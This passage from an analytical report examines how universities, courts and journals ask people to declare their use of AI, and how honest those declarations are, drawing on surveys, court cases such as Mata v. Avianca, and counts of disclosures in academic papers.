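Some people also misunderstand the task. In Newton's pilot, many participants who should have counted one true statement answered "5", because the fifth statement was the true one. Careless answers can even create an apparent gap between the lists. Someone who clicks at random averages 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five. If one student in ten did this in the Vietnamese study, they would add five percentage points to the estimate, whether or not they had cheated. Newton used the same number of answer options for both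 lists, which should mostly prevent this.

Students also differed on what counted as cheating. One of Newton's participants, who is dyslexic, had AI turn their own notes into a first draft, then edited it, and called that cheating. Another had ChatGPT write the essay plan and said that wasn't cheating. Yet 85 percent of students said they knew their university's rules on AI.

*Randomised response* uses a coin toss to hide individual answers. Each student is asked whether they cheated and tosses a coin privately, then says "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell from a "yes" whether that student cheated, but the overall share can still be estimated. If 60 percent say "yes", about 50 points come from students whose coin landed heads. The other 10 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20 percent of students cheated.

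Either method could replace an ordinary anonymous survey when a university estimates h, but either would need many students. Newton's list experiment used 1,256 people, and reducing its standard error to 2 points would take about 13,000. That may be feasible across a large university but not on a single course, and the result would still not show which declarations were false.

### Oral exams, supervised work and permitted-use scales

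Gonsalves told Kohli that universities have "no real mechanism to verify disclosure" and should assume that students use AI widely outside invigilated exams. She would rather tell students clearly what each task allows than ask for more detailed declarations afterwards. Permitted-use scales are meant to do this. The one by Perkins and colleagues (2024) has five levels, from no AI to full AI use. The University of Southampton's engineering and physical sciences faculty pairs a tier system with a choice of declaration formats, according to the university's *Why and how to construct an AI declaration*.

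A scale of permitted AI use reduces honest mistakes about what counts as "use" and makes it harder for a student to claim not to have understood the rule, but it doesn't check whether a declaration is true. At the top level, which allows any use of AI, students have no reason to lie. The middle levels are harder to enforce because a rule may allow AI to edit but not to write, and detectors often get that distinction wrong.

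An oral examination checks whether students understand what they handed in, which may be what the university cares about. It is weaker evidence of who wrote the work. In Wonkhe's survey, 38 percent of students said they sometimes submit work they couldn't fully explain without going back to their sources, and AI use was not among the main predictors of this. An examiner who treated a poor explanation as proof of AI use would therefore accuse many students who wrote the work themselves.

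Expecting a test may influence students more than the test itself. A biomedical science student told Wonkhe that before an exam they argue with the AI and have it quiz them, but for coursework "I just want it to help me get the thing finished". A maths student with an exam ahead and a computing student with only coursework described the same contrast. The evidence is suggestive at best, because these are a few volunteers in focus groups, and maths and computing students differ in other ways. But it fits the idea that students respond to what they expect somebody to check.

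Oral exams also disadvantage some students. One mature student said that many classmates found an interview-style assessment distressing. The student also said it did not reflect what they knew, because they express themselves better on paper. Examining everyone is expensive. A university could pick one student in ten at random, but if examiners recognised undeclared AI work half the time, p would be only 5 percent.

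Supervision lets staff observe some of a student's work directly. Future Campus' *AI forces assessment of process* describes proposals for students to write parts of a take-home essay under supervision, answer random questions in person after an online quiz, and have a tutor sign off a lab report during a live assessment. The tutor's signature is still an attestation for anyone who wasn't there, but it comes from somebody who saw the work and has less to gain by lying than the student does. It covers only what the tutor saw, and the student may have used a chatbot for the rest.

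Instructors can also compare submitted work with supervised work. *Guidance for Faculty on Addressing AI-Related Academic Integrity Issues*, from Harvard's Bok Center, lists a large gap between a student's submitted and in-class work on the same material as a potentially useful indicator in a misconduct case. Nerves or a bad day can also produce such a gap, so it needs supporting evidence.

A fully invigilated exam comes closest to verifying that a student used no AI, but students in Wonkhe's focus groups said timed, closed-book exams test memory rather than understanding. An exam also can't accommodate work that takes months, such as a dissertation. A university can supervise some stages of that work and question the student at the end, but it still has to take the student's word for most of the hours in between.

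## Court certifications of AI use

A court filing usually gets a more hostile reading than a student essay because the opposing lawyer's job is to find fault with it. The rules on AI in court filings go back to one brief that failed such a reading, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a New York federal court. A lawyer had used ChatGPT for legal research and cited six decisions that did not exist. When Judge Kevin Castel demanded copies, the lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had also made up. According to Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty and found that two lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they had misled the court.

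Three days after The New York Times reported on the case, Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas issued the first standing order on AI use, as Grossman and colleagues recount. A standing order is a rule that a judge sets for every case in their court. Starr required lawyers and people representing themselves to file a certificate when they first appeared in a case. It had to state either that generative AI would not draft any part of a filing or that a human would use printed law reports or a traditional legal database to check whatever it drafted. He would strike filings from anyone who had not filed the certificate.

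Starr's certificate was a promise about future briefs, so a lawyer could sign it sincerely in May and forget it by October. Within the next ten days, three other judges issued orders that applied to particular filings instead. One order covered AI of any kind, not just generative AI. Another required lawyers to name the tool and explain how they had used it. The third required them to identify the passages that AI had drafted and to certify that they had not disclosed confidential business information to the program.

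### What lawyers sign now

Current orders mostly require disclosure of any AI use, a statement that nobody used AI, or a statement that a person checked the citations, and many combine these. In the Northern District of Texas, a court-wide rule now requires the disclosure on the first page of a brief under its own heading, and the judge can ask which parts AI prepared, according to Yeary. One New York judge wants a detailed description of how the signer checked the AI's work.

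*In re: Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an order by a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in Jacksonville, requires signers to certify either that they used no generative AI in drafting or that a person reviewed everything it drafted and that every citation is real and accurate. If a filing violates the order, the judge may strike it without considering its arguments, and repeated violations can lead to dismissal of the case.

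These wordings differ in what could prove them false:

| What the signer states | Where | What could prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| AI helped, and where required, which parts it wrote | Northern District of Texas | A chat log that shows other uses |
| Either nobody used AI, or a person checked its work | One judge in Jacksonville | For "nobody used AI", a chat log; for "a person checked", a fake citation |
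| No AI in the research outside four legal databases, and a person checked every citation | Western District of North Carolina | For the research, a chat log; for the checking, a fake citation |
| The cited authorities exist and are accurately cited | Florida's state courts | Looking them up |

Under the either-or wording, a lawyer who admitted using AI has clearly broken the promise to check citations if one turns out to be fake. But a lawyer who certified that nobody used AI can still claim the error was human, and the court may be unable to show otherwise.

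Judge Nina Wang of Colorado requires a certification with every filing, whether or not anyone used AI. In April 2026, the plaintiff in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition* asked her to set the requirement aside as compelled speech under the First Amendment. He also argued that it encroached on work product, the private material that lawyers prepare for a case. Wang found all of his objections without merit. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026), a post on a law blog, supports her conclusion. Courts already make lawyers certify the length of a brief and, for certain kinds of brief, disclose who paid for it, and free speech is very limited in a courtroom.

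Wang was ruling on her own order, and her decision doesn't bind other courts, but the comparison with word-count certificates is hard to rebut. The work-product objection could be stronger against an order that, unlike Wang's, requires prompts or marked passages, since those might reveal how a lawyer planned the case.

### How a false certification comes to light

The signed statement is filed with the brief, and usually nobody checks it. Canada's Federal Court requires a declaration of AI use. Judge Alan Diner of that court said in a video that judges and their clerks could look into a filing, but he hoped opposing lawyers would do most of the checking (Schmitz, 2024, *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure*).

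Those lawyers can most easily check whether the cited cases exist. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free software from the non-profit Free Law Project that compares a brief's citations with more than 18 million in its database and flags any it can't find. Someone still has to read each case to learn whether it supports the argument. Neither step reveals who or what wrote the brief, so a false certification tends to be discovered only when the brief also contains a bad citation.

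In *Doe v. University of North Carolina System*, the plaintiff's lawyers, Fred DeVore and Rob Wilder, filed five briefs with citation errors, although they had signed certifications that they had verified every statement and citation. The university's lawyers pointed out some of the errors. DeVore and Wilder then had to use their two reply briefs to address the mistakes instead of advancing their client's case.

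In November 2025, Judge Martin Reidinger of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina ordered everyone who had worked on a set of briefs to explain why he should not sanction them. His *Order to Show Cause* (2025) lists two cases that did not appear to exist, quotations missing from the cases cited for them, and real cases that the briefs misdescribed or that were irrelevant. At a hearing nine days later, the lawyers admitted the errors and blamed most of them on misusing AI and failing to check its output. They offered to write an article in the state bar journal to warn others, and Reidinger kept the matter open until the article appeared in the summer of 2026.

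DeVore's volunteer helpers had sent him invented quotations. Wilder, by contrast, had relied on a commercial legal research program for several quotations and, in his words, "checked the cases but not the quotes". The court's rule allows AI that is built into four named legal databases. If Wilder's program was one of those, he may have used a permitted tool but still broken the rule by not checking the quotations. Reidinger answered that a lawyer has not checked a case without verifying that it contains the quotation or supports the point.

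In the 2026 order that ended the matter, which Reason reproduces, Reidinger criticised the lawyers for playing down their errors in three short paragraphs. He still accepted the article as a good-faith effort, noted their long record of exemplary conduct and imposed no sanctions. A heavier penalty might make lawyers in their position check more carefully, but it could not have made DeVore disclose AI use that he didn't know about.

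The same court learned even less in *Smith v. Polk Co.*, where the source of the fabricated quotations remained unknown. The plaintiff's lawyer had not filed the required certification either, which she called an oversight. She told the judge that she did not use AI for legal research, that she ran her briefs through LexisNexis software to check citations, and that the AI program in her practice "cannot hallucinate". She offered nothing to corroborate this. As Berman reports, the judge also objected that software could not replace the attorney or paralegal check that the rule requires. But he closed the matter with a warning because she had accepted responsibility.

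The judge could have ordered her to name the program and produce its logs and her drafts, but he didn't need them to hold her responsible. Courts often don't find out which tool a lawyer used. Vaquill AI examined 587 American entries involving lawyers in a public database of AI hallucination cases. About four-fifths of them listed the AI tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

Admitting the cause of an error can reduce a lawyer's punishment, but that incentive applies only after someone finds a fake case. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It added that it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their AI use and apologised when they corrected the filing. Candour also counted in favour of the lawyer in *Barteca*, the Connecticut case about unchecked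 quotations, though he still had to pay $3,500 and the judge referred him to a grievance committee.

### How many people declare AI use

Canada's Federal Court has published unusually clear figures on compliance. Since December 2023, it has required a signed declaration when a document prepared for a case contains AI-generated content. In May 2024, it promised that judges would not hold a declaration against anyone. By November, it had received two declarations. For the whole of 2024, Chief Justice Paul Crampton counted "only three or four" in almost 28,000 filings, according to CBA National's *'If you're going to be using AI, we want to know'*.

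Crampton suggested that people might not be using AI to draft, might not know about the rule, or might be ignoring it. Later reports make the first explanation less likely. The Canadian Bar Association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) record only four or five declarations by May 2025, although more than half of those at a recent immigration law meeting had said they used AI. That October, Crampton said there were still very few (Schmitz, 2025, *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*). The court did not take part in a 2026 survey of Canadian courts that might have produced a newer figure.

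Lawyers don't have to declare every use of AI. Diner told them to declare it when the AI was in effect a co-author. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for the leading cases must declare that, even after checking them all, but doesn't have to declare using only a grammar checker. The 28,000 filings also seem to be new cases rather than single documents, since immigration cases alone accounted for more than 24,000. But if AI had generated content in only 1 percent of them, about 280 would have needed a declaration. With four declarations, h, the share of AI users who admit it, would then be about 1.4 percent.

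The court's promise removed only some of the reasons not to declare AI use. Crampton explained that a declaration is meant to let the other side look harder at the citations and evidence. The penalty for not declaring AI use was also small at first. In June 2025, the court made its first order for a lawyer to pay costs personally over undisclosed AI use, which two fake citations had revealed. The amount was $100. Crampton later warned of larger awards and contempt proceedings.

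Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, used the detector Pangram to look for AI text in US federal civil complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. They randomly sampled 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026. Pangram detected AI text in 1.0 percent of complaints from 2023, 3.5 percent from 2024, 10.5 percent from 2025 and 18.0 percent from early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the last figure could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 24 percent.

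The sample included complaints from lawyers and from people representing themselves. It leaned towards lawyers because it came from a public archive filled by users of a browser extension, who are disproportionately attorneys, journalists and legal researchers. If people representing themselves use AI more than lawyers do, the true share is higher.

The Canadian count is from 2024, so the comparable American figure is 3.5 percent rather than 18 percent. At that rate, about 980 of the 28,000 Canadian filings would have contained AI text, but there were only three or four declarations. The comparison is loose because the countries differ and most of the Canadian filings were immigration cases. Still, the declarations could be complete only if the Canadian rate of AI use were less than 1/200 of the American rate.

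Shah and Levy did not compare the flagged complaints with any certifications, so their results don't show that American lawyers made false certifications. Many of the people who filed the complaints may also have had no duty to disclose AI use. A judge's own order may not apply to a complaint, which is usually filed before the case has a judge. Researchers could avoid that problem by studying filings in Nebraska or Hawaii, where the federal courts have district-wide disclosure rules. The share of flagged filings there that came with a disclosure would give a direct estimate of h.

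Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises Shah and Levy's study for relying on a detector, Pangram, that nobody had benchmarked on legal text. It also wrongly describes all 1,600 complaints as coming from people without lawyers. The criticism of the detector is only partly right. Half of the complaints dated from 2019 to 2022, and Pangram flagged just one of those 800, which is a reasonable test of false alarms on older legal writing. That test doesn't measure how much AI text Pangram missed, but any misses would make the 18 percent too low. But Shah and Levy counted a complaint if Pangram gave a probability above zero that it contained AI text, so some of the 18 percent may be mostly human work.

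Georgetown's stronger objection concerns the study's finding that the share of federal civil cases brought by people without lawyers rose from about 11 to 16.8 percent. Shah and Levy think AI played a part in the rise. Georgetown replies that household debt and weaker federal enforcement could also have sent more people to court on their own. That would change the explanation for the rise but not the estimate of AI text in complaints.

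### What the count of fake citations can show

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps the best-known list of AI errors in court, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It collects decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. The list had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Of the 2,184 cases listed in October, 1,492 were American, and 885 of those involved people representing themselves.

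The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Court orders might have contributed to the fall, but Charlotin mainly credits better AI models. The fall may also be smaller than it looks. The database now lists 944 cases from before 2026, but it held only about 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). About a quarter of the older cases therefore seem to have been added late, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too.

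Even a complete list of these decisions could not show whether certification orders work. The number of decisions depends on how many briefs people file, how often opponents look up the citations and whether the judge writes about what they find. A new order might reduce that number by leading lawyers to check their own briefs, and also increase it by leading their opponents to check more closely. The list also leaves out every AI-assisted brief that caused no trouble, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

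A better test would take random briefs from courts with and without an order, from before and after the order began, and look up every citation. Free software makes that feasible. The test would measure whether orders reduce fake citations, but not whether lawyers are honest about using AI.

### Is Rule 11 enough?

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure barred invented law from American federal court filings long before ChatGPT. Anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. Castel wrote in *Mata* that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'".

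Grossman and colleagues argued in 2023 that court orders on AI use mostly repeat lawyers' existing duty under Rule 11 and create new problems: judges define AI differently, lawyers may avoid useful tools for fear of breaking an order, and disclosures can reveal legal strategy. The National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) adds that a lawyer who recklessly files unchecked citations is already ignoring Rule 11, so a disclosure requirement is unlikely to help.

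In 2023, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its work. The court decided against the rule in 2024. Even without the rule, it fined a lawyer $2,500 over AI errors in *Fletcher v. Experian* in February 2026, and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. Federal judges in Alexandria, Virginia, also plan no orders on AI use but have told lawyers to expect sanctions for citing invented cases, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

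Judges who favour AI orders value them partly as reminders. In *AI Disclosures in Court Filings*, Benjamin, a Miami-Dade county judge, describes a local order as reinforcing duties of competence and candour that lawyers already had. Some lawyers evidently need the reminder, since Reidinger concluded that DeVore and Wilder had not understood the tools they were using. But both had signed the court's certification and still filed invented material. A warning on the court's website or filing system could give the same reminder without a signature, and the experiments on honesty pledges give little reason to think that signing a finished document adds much.

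The other argument for a specific order is that it makes sanctions easier, because a judge can punish a missing certificate without first deciding what a reasonable inquiry would have been. The exact wording also helped Reidinger, who could quote it when DeVore claimed that his certification had been true. The advantage is probably real but small, since the order that began the proceedings against DeVore and Wilder relied on Rule 11 and did not mention the certifications.

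Unlike Rule 11, disclosure can warn the other side to look for AI errors. This matters most for evidence, because the other side can't catch an invented witness quotation by searching a legal database. But in Canada, almost nobody disclosed their AI use.

Florida courts tried both disclosure and certification within six months. From January 2026, the state courts in Miami-Dade required anyone who used generative AI to say so on the face of the filing. Florida's Seventh Circuit, a group of state trial courts, also made filers certify that they had personally verified its accuracy. Gillespie (2026) reports in *Broward, Miami Dade courts issue order transparency on AI usage* that Broward County's courts issued an order in May matching Miami-Dade's.

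A week later, the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) replaced all such orders. Florida courts may no longer require people to disclose AI use in their filings. Since 15 June, everyone who signs a filing has instead represented that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The justices called the local orders reasonable but wanted one rule for the whole state.

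The change replaced a statement about how people wrote a filing, which outsiders mostly can't check, with one about its contents, which they can. Florida's older rule asks signers to vouch for the grounds of a filing only to the best of their knowledge and belief. The new clause is stricter because it has no such limit, so a lawyer in DeVore's position would have made a false representation whatever he knew about his helpers, though a judge could consider his ignorance when choosing a penalty. The change does not bind the federal judge in Jacksonville, so a lawyer there may still owe an AI certification in federal court but not in state court.

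Other courts ask about AI use case by case. The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* requires disclosure in certain circumstances and otherwise whenever the court asks. In British Columbia's Provincial Court, people must disclose how much they used AI if a judge asks, and refusing can lead to costs or contempt proceedings. The answers are still attestations, but a judge who has found something odd can ask about drafts and logs.

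### Filing a copy of every case

The National Law Review article proposes that courts stop relying on the signer's word that cited cases exist. Under its "citation authentication" rule, a lawyer would file a folder containing a copy of every case cited in the brief. The court's filing system would compare the brief's list of authorities with the folder and reject the brief if any case was missing. A judge would then learn of many fake citations before they entered the record, instead of weeks later from an opponent.

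One objection is the extra work and storage. The article replies that lawyers should already be opening every case and can download each one as they go. That is fair for most lawyers, but people without a lawyer may struggle to find free copies of some decisions.

A more serious weakness is that the filer supplies the copies. The article says a hallucinated case would have no text to file, but the lawyers in *Mata* filed invented opinions when Castel asked for them. A system that only matches names and citations would have accepted those opinions. Courts could fix this by checking each citation against an independent database, such as Free Law Project's, and asking for a copy only when there is no match. *Canadian Lawyer survey* (Mach, 2026) reports that British Columbia's Provincial Court and Quebec's Court of Appeal use a simpler version of this, encouraging people to link to the cases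 they cite. A link to an established legal database takes the reader to a text that the filer can't edit.

The proposed check would also miss invented quotations from real cases, the problem in *Smith v. Polk Co.* and in Wilder's briefs. Software could search the text of each case for the quoted words and flag any it didn't find. A careful reader would still have to judge whether a real case supports the argument.

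## Authors' disclosures to journals and conferences

Expert reviewers read most scientific papers before publication, but they have less to gain than an opposing lawyer from exposing a false statement about AI. Journals therefore rely mostly on what authors tell them. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) checked the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. About 70 percent had a policy on AI writing: 3,556 required authors to disclose it, 27 banned it, and two allowed it without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

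### What journals ask and who checks

Medical journals that mention AI nearly always require authors to disclose its use. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* reports this requirement at 96 of 97 such journals in neurology, and *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* reports it at 79 of 84 in endocrinology.

Journals and conferences vary much more in how much detail they want. At an editors' panel recorded in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), Hswen described the strict approach of the medical journal *JAMA* and wanted authors to report the tool, its version, the prompts, the dates and the part that AI played in the research. In its *Abstract Submission Guidelines* (2025), the American Association for Cancer Research asks for a single sentence at the end of a meeting abstract if AI produced any of the text. IOP Publishing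 only encourages its authors to be "transparent", according to its magazine *Physics World*.

A detailed statement is easier to refute because an editor can compare the prompts and dates it lists with a chat log, while "we used AI for editing" is consistent with almost any log. Glickman, another panellist, said that authors who try several models and keep the output they prefer should disclose this, because choosing after seeing the results can bias the conclusions.

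Most of the journals that He and Bu examined ask for the disclosure in the paper itself, usually in the methods section, just before the references, or in the acknowledgments. A few collect it through the submission system or the cover letter, where readers may never see it.

Editors may notice whether a paper includes a disclosure, but they have little means of telling whether it is true. In *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, a study of editors at health-education journals, one editor called the disclosures "a little messy". Another had never seen one in the methods section, where the journal suggests putting it. The *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions* asks for no disclosure because its office can't screen for AI use consistently. Few journals take that position, but it is coherent, because if the chance of exposure is close to zero, a disclosure rule mostly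 burdens authors who would have been honest anyway.

### 76 disclosures in 75,172 papers

He and Bu used Liang and colleagues' word-frequency method to estimate the amount of AI text in 5.2 million abstracts. From 2023, the amount grew at about the same rate in journals with and without an AI policy, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

He and Bu conclude that the policies have largely failed, but equal growth in AI use at journals with and without a policy is weak evidence for that. A disclosure rule doesn't ask authors to use less AI, so use could have grown equally fast in both groups even if every author had obeyed. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal adopted its policy, so they count a journal that introduced one in late 2024 as having had it since 2021.

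Their count of disclosures is more relevant to honesty. They searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for phrases about AI tools, then had a language model judge whether each passage disclosed help with writing. Only 76 papers, or 0.1 percent, disclosed such help. The rate rose from 0.01 percent in early 2023 to 0.43 percent in the first quarter of 2025, but the estimated share of AI text in that quarter was about 40 times the disclosure rate.

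The overall figure of 0.1 percent is low partly because more than half of the papers date from 2023, when many journals had no rule and some authors had finished writing before ChatGPT existed. The ratio of 40 to 1 avoids that problem, but it is based on at most 19 disclosures (0.43 percent of the sample's 4,513 papers from 2025), so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere between about 25 to 1 and 65 to 1.

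He and Bu describe the 76 disclosures as statements in the methods or acknowledgments, so they may have missed some that authors put just before the references. They also couldn't see answers on submission forms. Many journals exempt grammar and spelling checks, so some authors had nothing they were obliged to disclose. That exemption probably explains little of the gap, since Liang and colleagues found that proofreading by ChatGPT barely changed their estimates. Heavier polishing is more of a problem, because He and Bu can't distinguish it from text that AI wrote outright.

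Another error works in the opposite direction, because the word-frequency method estimates the share of sentences that came from AI, not the share of papers that used it. If 17 percent of sentences came from AI and a typical AI-assisted abstract were half AI text, about 34 percent of papers would have used AI, and the ratio would be 80 to 1.

Most AI-assisted papers in early 2025 therefore probably carried no disclosure. Even if He and Bu had missed nine out of ten disclosures, the ratio would still be 4 to 1. Journal policies don't seem to have increased disclosure much, since two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with a policy, and those journals published about the same share of all the papers.

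### Detected and declared use in medicine

Publishers can compare a detector's results with what authors declared when they submitted. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran Pangram's detector on 46,500 abstracts submitted to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research from 2021 to 2024. It flagged 40 of the 18,467 abstracts from before ChatGPT, a false-positive rate of 0.22 percent, and 2,749 of the 11,959 from 2024, or 23 percent. At the same false-positive rate, about 26 of the 2024 flags would be wrong. But the detector could not distinguish text that AI had written from text that AI had translated or edited.

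The association requires authors to disclose AI use. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a report in Nature that "less than 25% of authors disclosed their use of AI". This could mean 25 percent of the authors who used AI or 25 percent of all authors. If it means authors who used AI, then h, the share of users who admit it, is below 25 percent, and with 23 percent of authors using AI, more than 18 percent of the denials are false. If it means all authors, a figure just under 25 percent would be about as high as the share of flagged abstracts, and nearly everyone could have been honest. The phrase "their use" suggests the first reading.

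Figures from the BMJ Group, another medical publisher, make low disclosure more plausible. Since April 2024, it has required every submitting author to answer a question about AI. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues found in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* that authors disclosed AI use in 1,431 of 25,114 submissions (5.7 percent) to 49 BMJ journals from then to November. If BMJ authors used AI as often as the cancer researchers did, h would be about 25 percent.

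AlFayyad and colleagues instead compare the 5.7 percent with surveys in which 50 to 76 percent of researchers said they used AI. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because a researcher who uses AI may not have used it on a particular manuscript.

The declarations seem to reflect real differences in use. Authors in Oceania and North America were the least likely to disclose AI use to BMJ journals, and Evanko and Di Natale found AI text less than half as often in manuscripts from English-speaking countries as in others.

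Since 2023, the JAMA Network's 13 journals have asked authors whether they used AI. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues counted 2,257 declarations of AI use in 82,829 submissions, or 2.7 percent. The monthly rate rose from 1.6 percent in September 2023 to 4.2 percent in May 2025. Half of the authors who declared AI use said they used it for language and editing, while 8.2 percent said it had generated or drafted content.

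Where authors disclose AI use can matter a lot, as figures from one of these journals, *JAMA Network Open*, show. Wolfrath and colleagues searched the acknowledgments of 7,251 articles it published between January 2022 and March 2025. Only 15, or 0.2 percent, disclosed that a language model had helped with the writing. On the submission form, 4.1 percent of the journal's authors declared AI use.

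The form covers more kinds of use, and Wolfrath and colleagues' period starts before ChatGPT. But even if all 15 articles came from the second half of that period, the published rate would be only about 0.4 percent. If declared uses at this journal were like those in the whole network, about 2.4 percent of its authors used the form to declare help with language or drafting. Journals might have rejected more of those papers, but it seems likely that some authors told the editors about their AI use and left it out of the article. An outsider who compares detector flags with published acknowledgments would count these authors as hiding their AI use.

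Wolfrath and colleagues compared articles' disclosures of AI writing help with the results of a detector, Originality.ai. The detector flagged 195 articles, six of which disclosed such help. It missed the other nine articles that disclosed it, perhaps because AI had contributed too little text.

### Computer science and mathematics

Authors in some other fields disclose AI use far more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosures in 64 percent of 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and in 40 percent of 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. ICLR encouraged authors to describe AI use in a separate section, while EMNLP let them disclose it in the paper or on a checklist.

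Even at ICLR's rate, if 80 percent of authors had used AI, about 44 percent of the papers without a disclosure would be AI-assisted.

*In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, by Abrishami, found that the share of new mathematics preprints with such an acknowledgment rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August. Preprints are papers that authors post online, usually before a journal has accepted them. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* put the share at about half by late November.

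De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, read all 152 preprints posted in two fields of mathematics during one week in September. Of these, 53 reported using AI for the mathematics, and eight reported using it only for tasks such as language or figures. Six stated that the authors had used no AI, and the other 85 had no statement.

De Bie then emailed every paper's authors to ask for a disclosure or a statement that they had used no AI. Only 33 replies had arrived by the time he wrote, but several authors promised to add a statement when they revised their paper. Some authors who had disclosed nothing were therefore probably not hiding AI use, since they were willing to answer when asked.

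The counts cover different years and kinds of statement, so they allow only a rough comparison:

| Papers | Where authors disclosed AI use | Share disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| Leading journals, 2023 to 2025 | Published text | 0.1% |
| JAMA Network submissions, 2023 to 2025 | Required question | 2.7% |
| BMJ Group submissions, 2024 | Required question | 5.7% |
| EMNLP 2025, accepted papers | Paper or checklist | 40% |
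| ICLR 2026, submissions | Mostly a separate section | 64% |
| Preprints in two fields of mathematics, September 2026 | Anywhere in the paper | 40% |

The later dates explain only part of the difference. *Lexical Diffusion* found that 28 of 633 articles (4.4 percent) published in an ophthalmology journal between January 2024 and May 2026 disclosed AI writing help. Abrishami reports in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* that 17 percent of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model.

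### What the statements say

A high disclosure rate doesn't guarantee informative disclosures. Among the ICLR papers with a disclosure, 96.5 percent mentioned editing the paper and 16.1 percent mentioned writing or editing code. Only 2.1 percent mentioned generating synthetic data, the task for which the researchers surveyed by Mohapatra and Pruthi thought disclosure most necessary. Authors may use AI less for that task, so the low figure doesn't prove that they are hiding anything.

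Nearly half of the ICLR disclosures also listed tasks for which the authors had not used AI. Claims of non-use are harder to check than claims of use, and an author can copy them from elsewhere. Mohapatra and Pruthi found one statement, word for word, in 95 submissions. In it, the authors state that a language model polished the text but had no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design, and that they take full responsibility. Overlapping authorship did not explain the repetition, and Pangram flagged the statement as AI-generated.

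The statement could be true of all 95 papers, because polishing is the most common use authors report. Lawyers also reuse standard certifications, and nobody concludes from this that they are false. But a statement that authors didn't write for their own paper is little evidence that they thought about what AI had done in it. If a chatbot wrote the statement, the chatbot may have added the denial about ideas and methods without any information on how the authors worked.

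Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest a template that would make such statements more specific. Authors would have to say separately whether they used AI to generate synthetic data, develop theoretical models or propose hypotheses, and describe how they checked the output. Anyone who wanted to hide one of these uses would have to deny that specific use. Because a template would make identical wording normal, editors would have to look for repetition in the descriptions of checking.

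Ahmetoglu and colleagues designed DAISY, their disclosure form, to produce a ready-made statement in neutral language and to let authors reuse their answers across submissions. Both features make honest disclosure less work, but authors could reuse an old answer that doesn't fit the new paper.

### Why many authors disclose nothing

He and Bu suggest that authors fear editors and reviewers will think less of their work. The experiments on trust make that fear reasonable. Matsubara (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that journals rarely explain how they will treat a disclosure, and adds that authors with awkward English may worry that a journal will ask why they didn't use AI. Disclosing a translation can reveal that an author is not a native speaker, so Mohapatra and Pruthi propose hiding disclosures of language help from reviewers.

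Alex Glynn, a research-literacy specialist at the University of Louisville, compares undisclosed AI use to an undisclosed conflict of interest and rejects He and Bu's description of silence as a "cautious approach". "I would describe it as a lie," he told Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*. "Lie" is a fair word for knowingly answering "no" to a direct question, such as those on the BMJ and JAMA forms, but it is harder to apply to someone who didn't mention AI in the acknowledgments because they thought their use was exempt.

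Stigma also can't easily explain why ICLR's disclosure rate was so much higher than the medical journals'. ICLR reviewers can read the disclosure in the paper, yet most authors included one. Stigma may better explain which uses authors disclose, since they mostly admit to the ones readers mind least.

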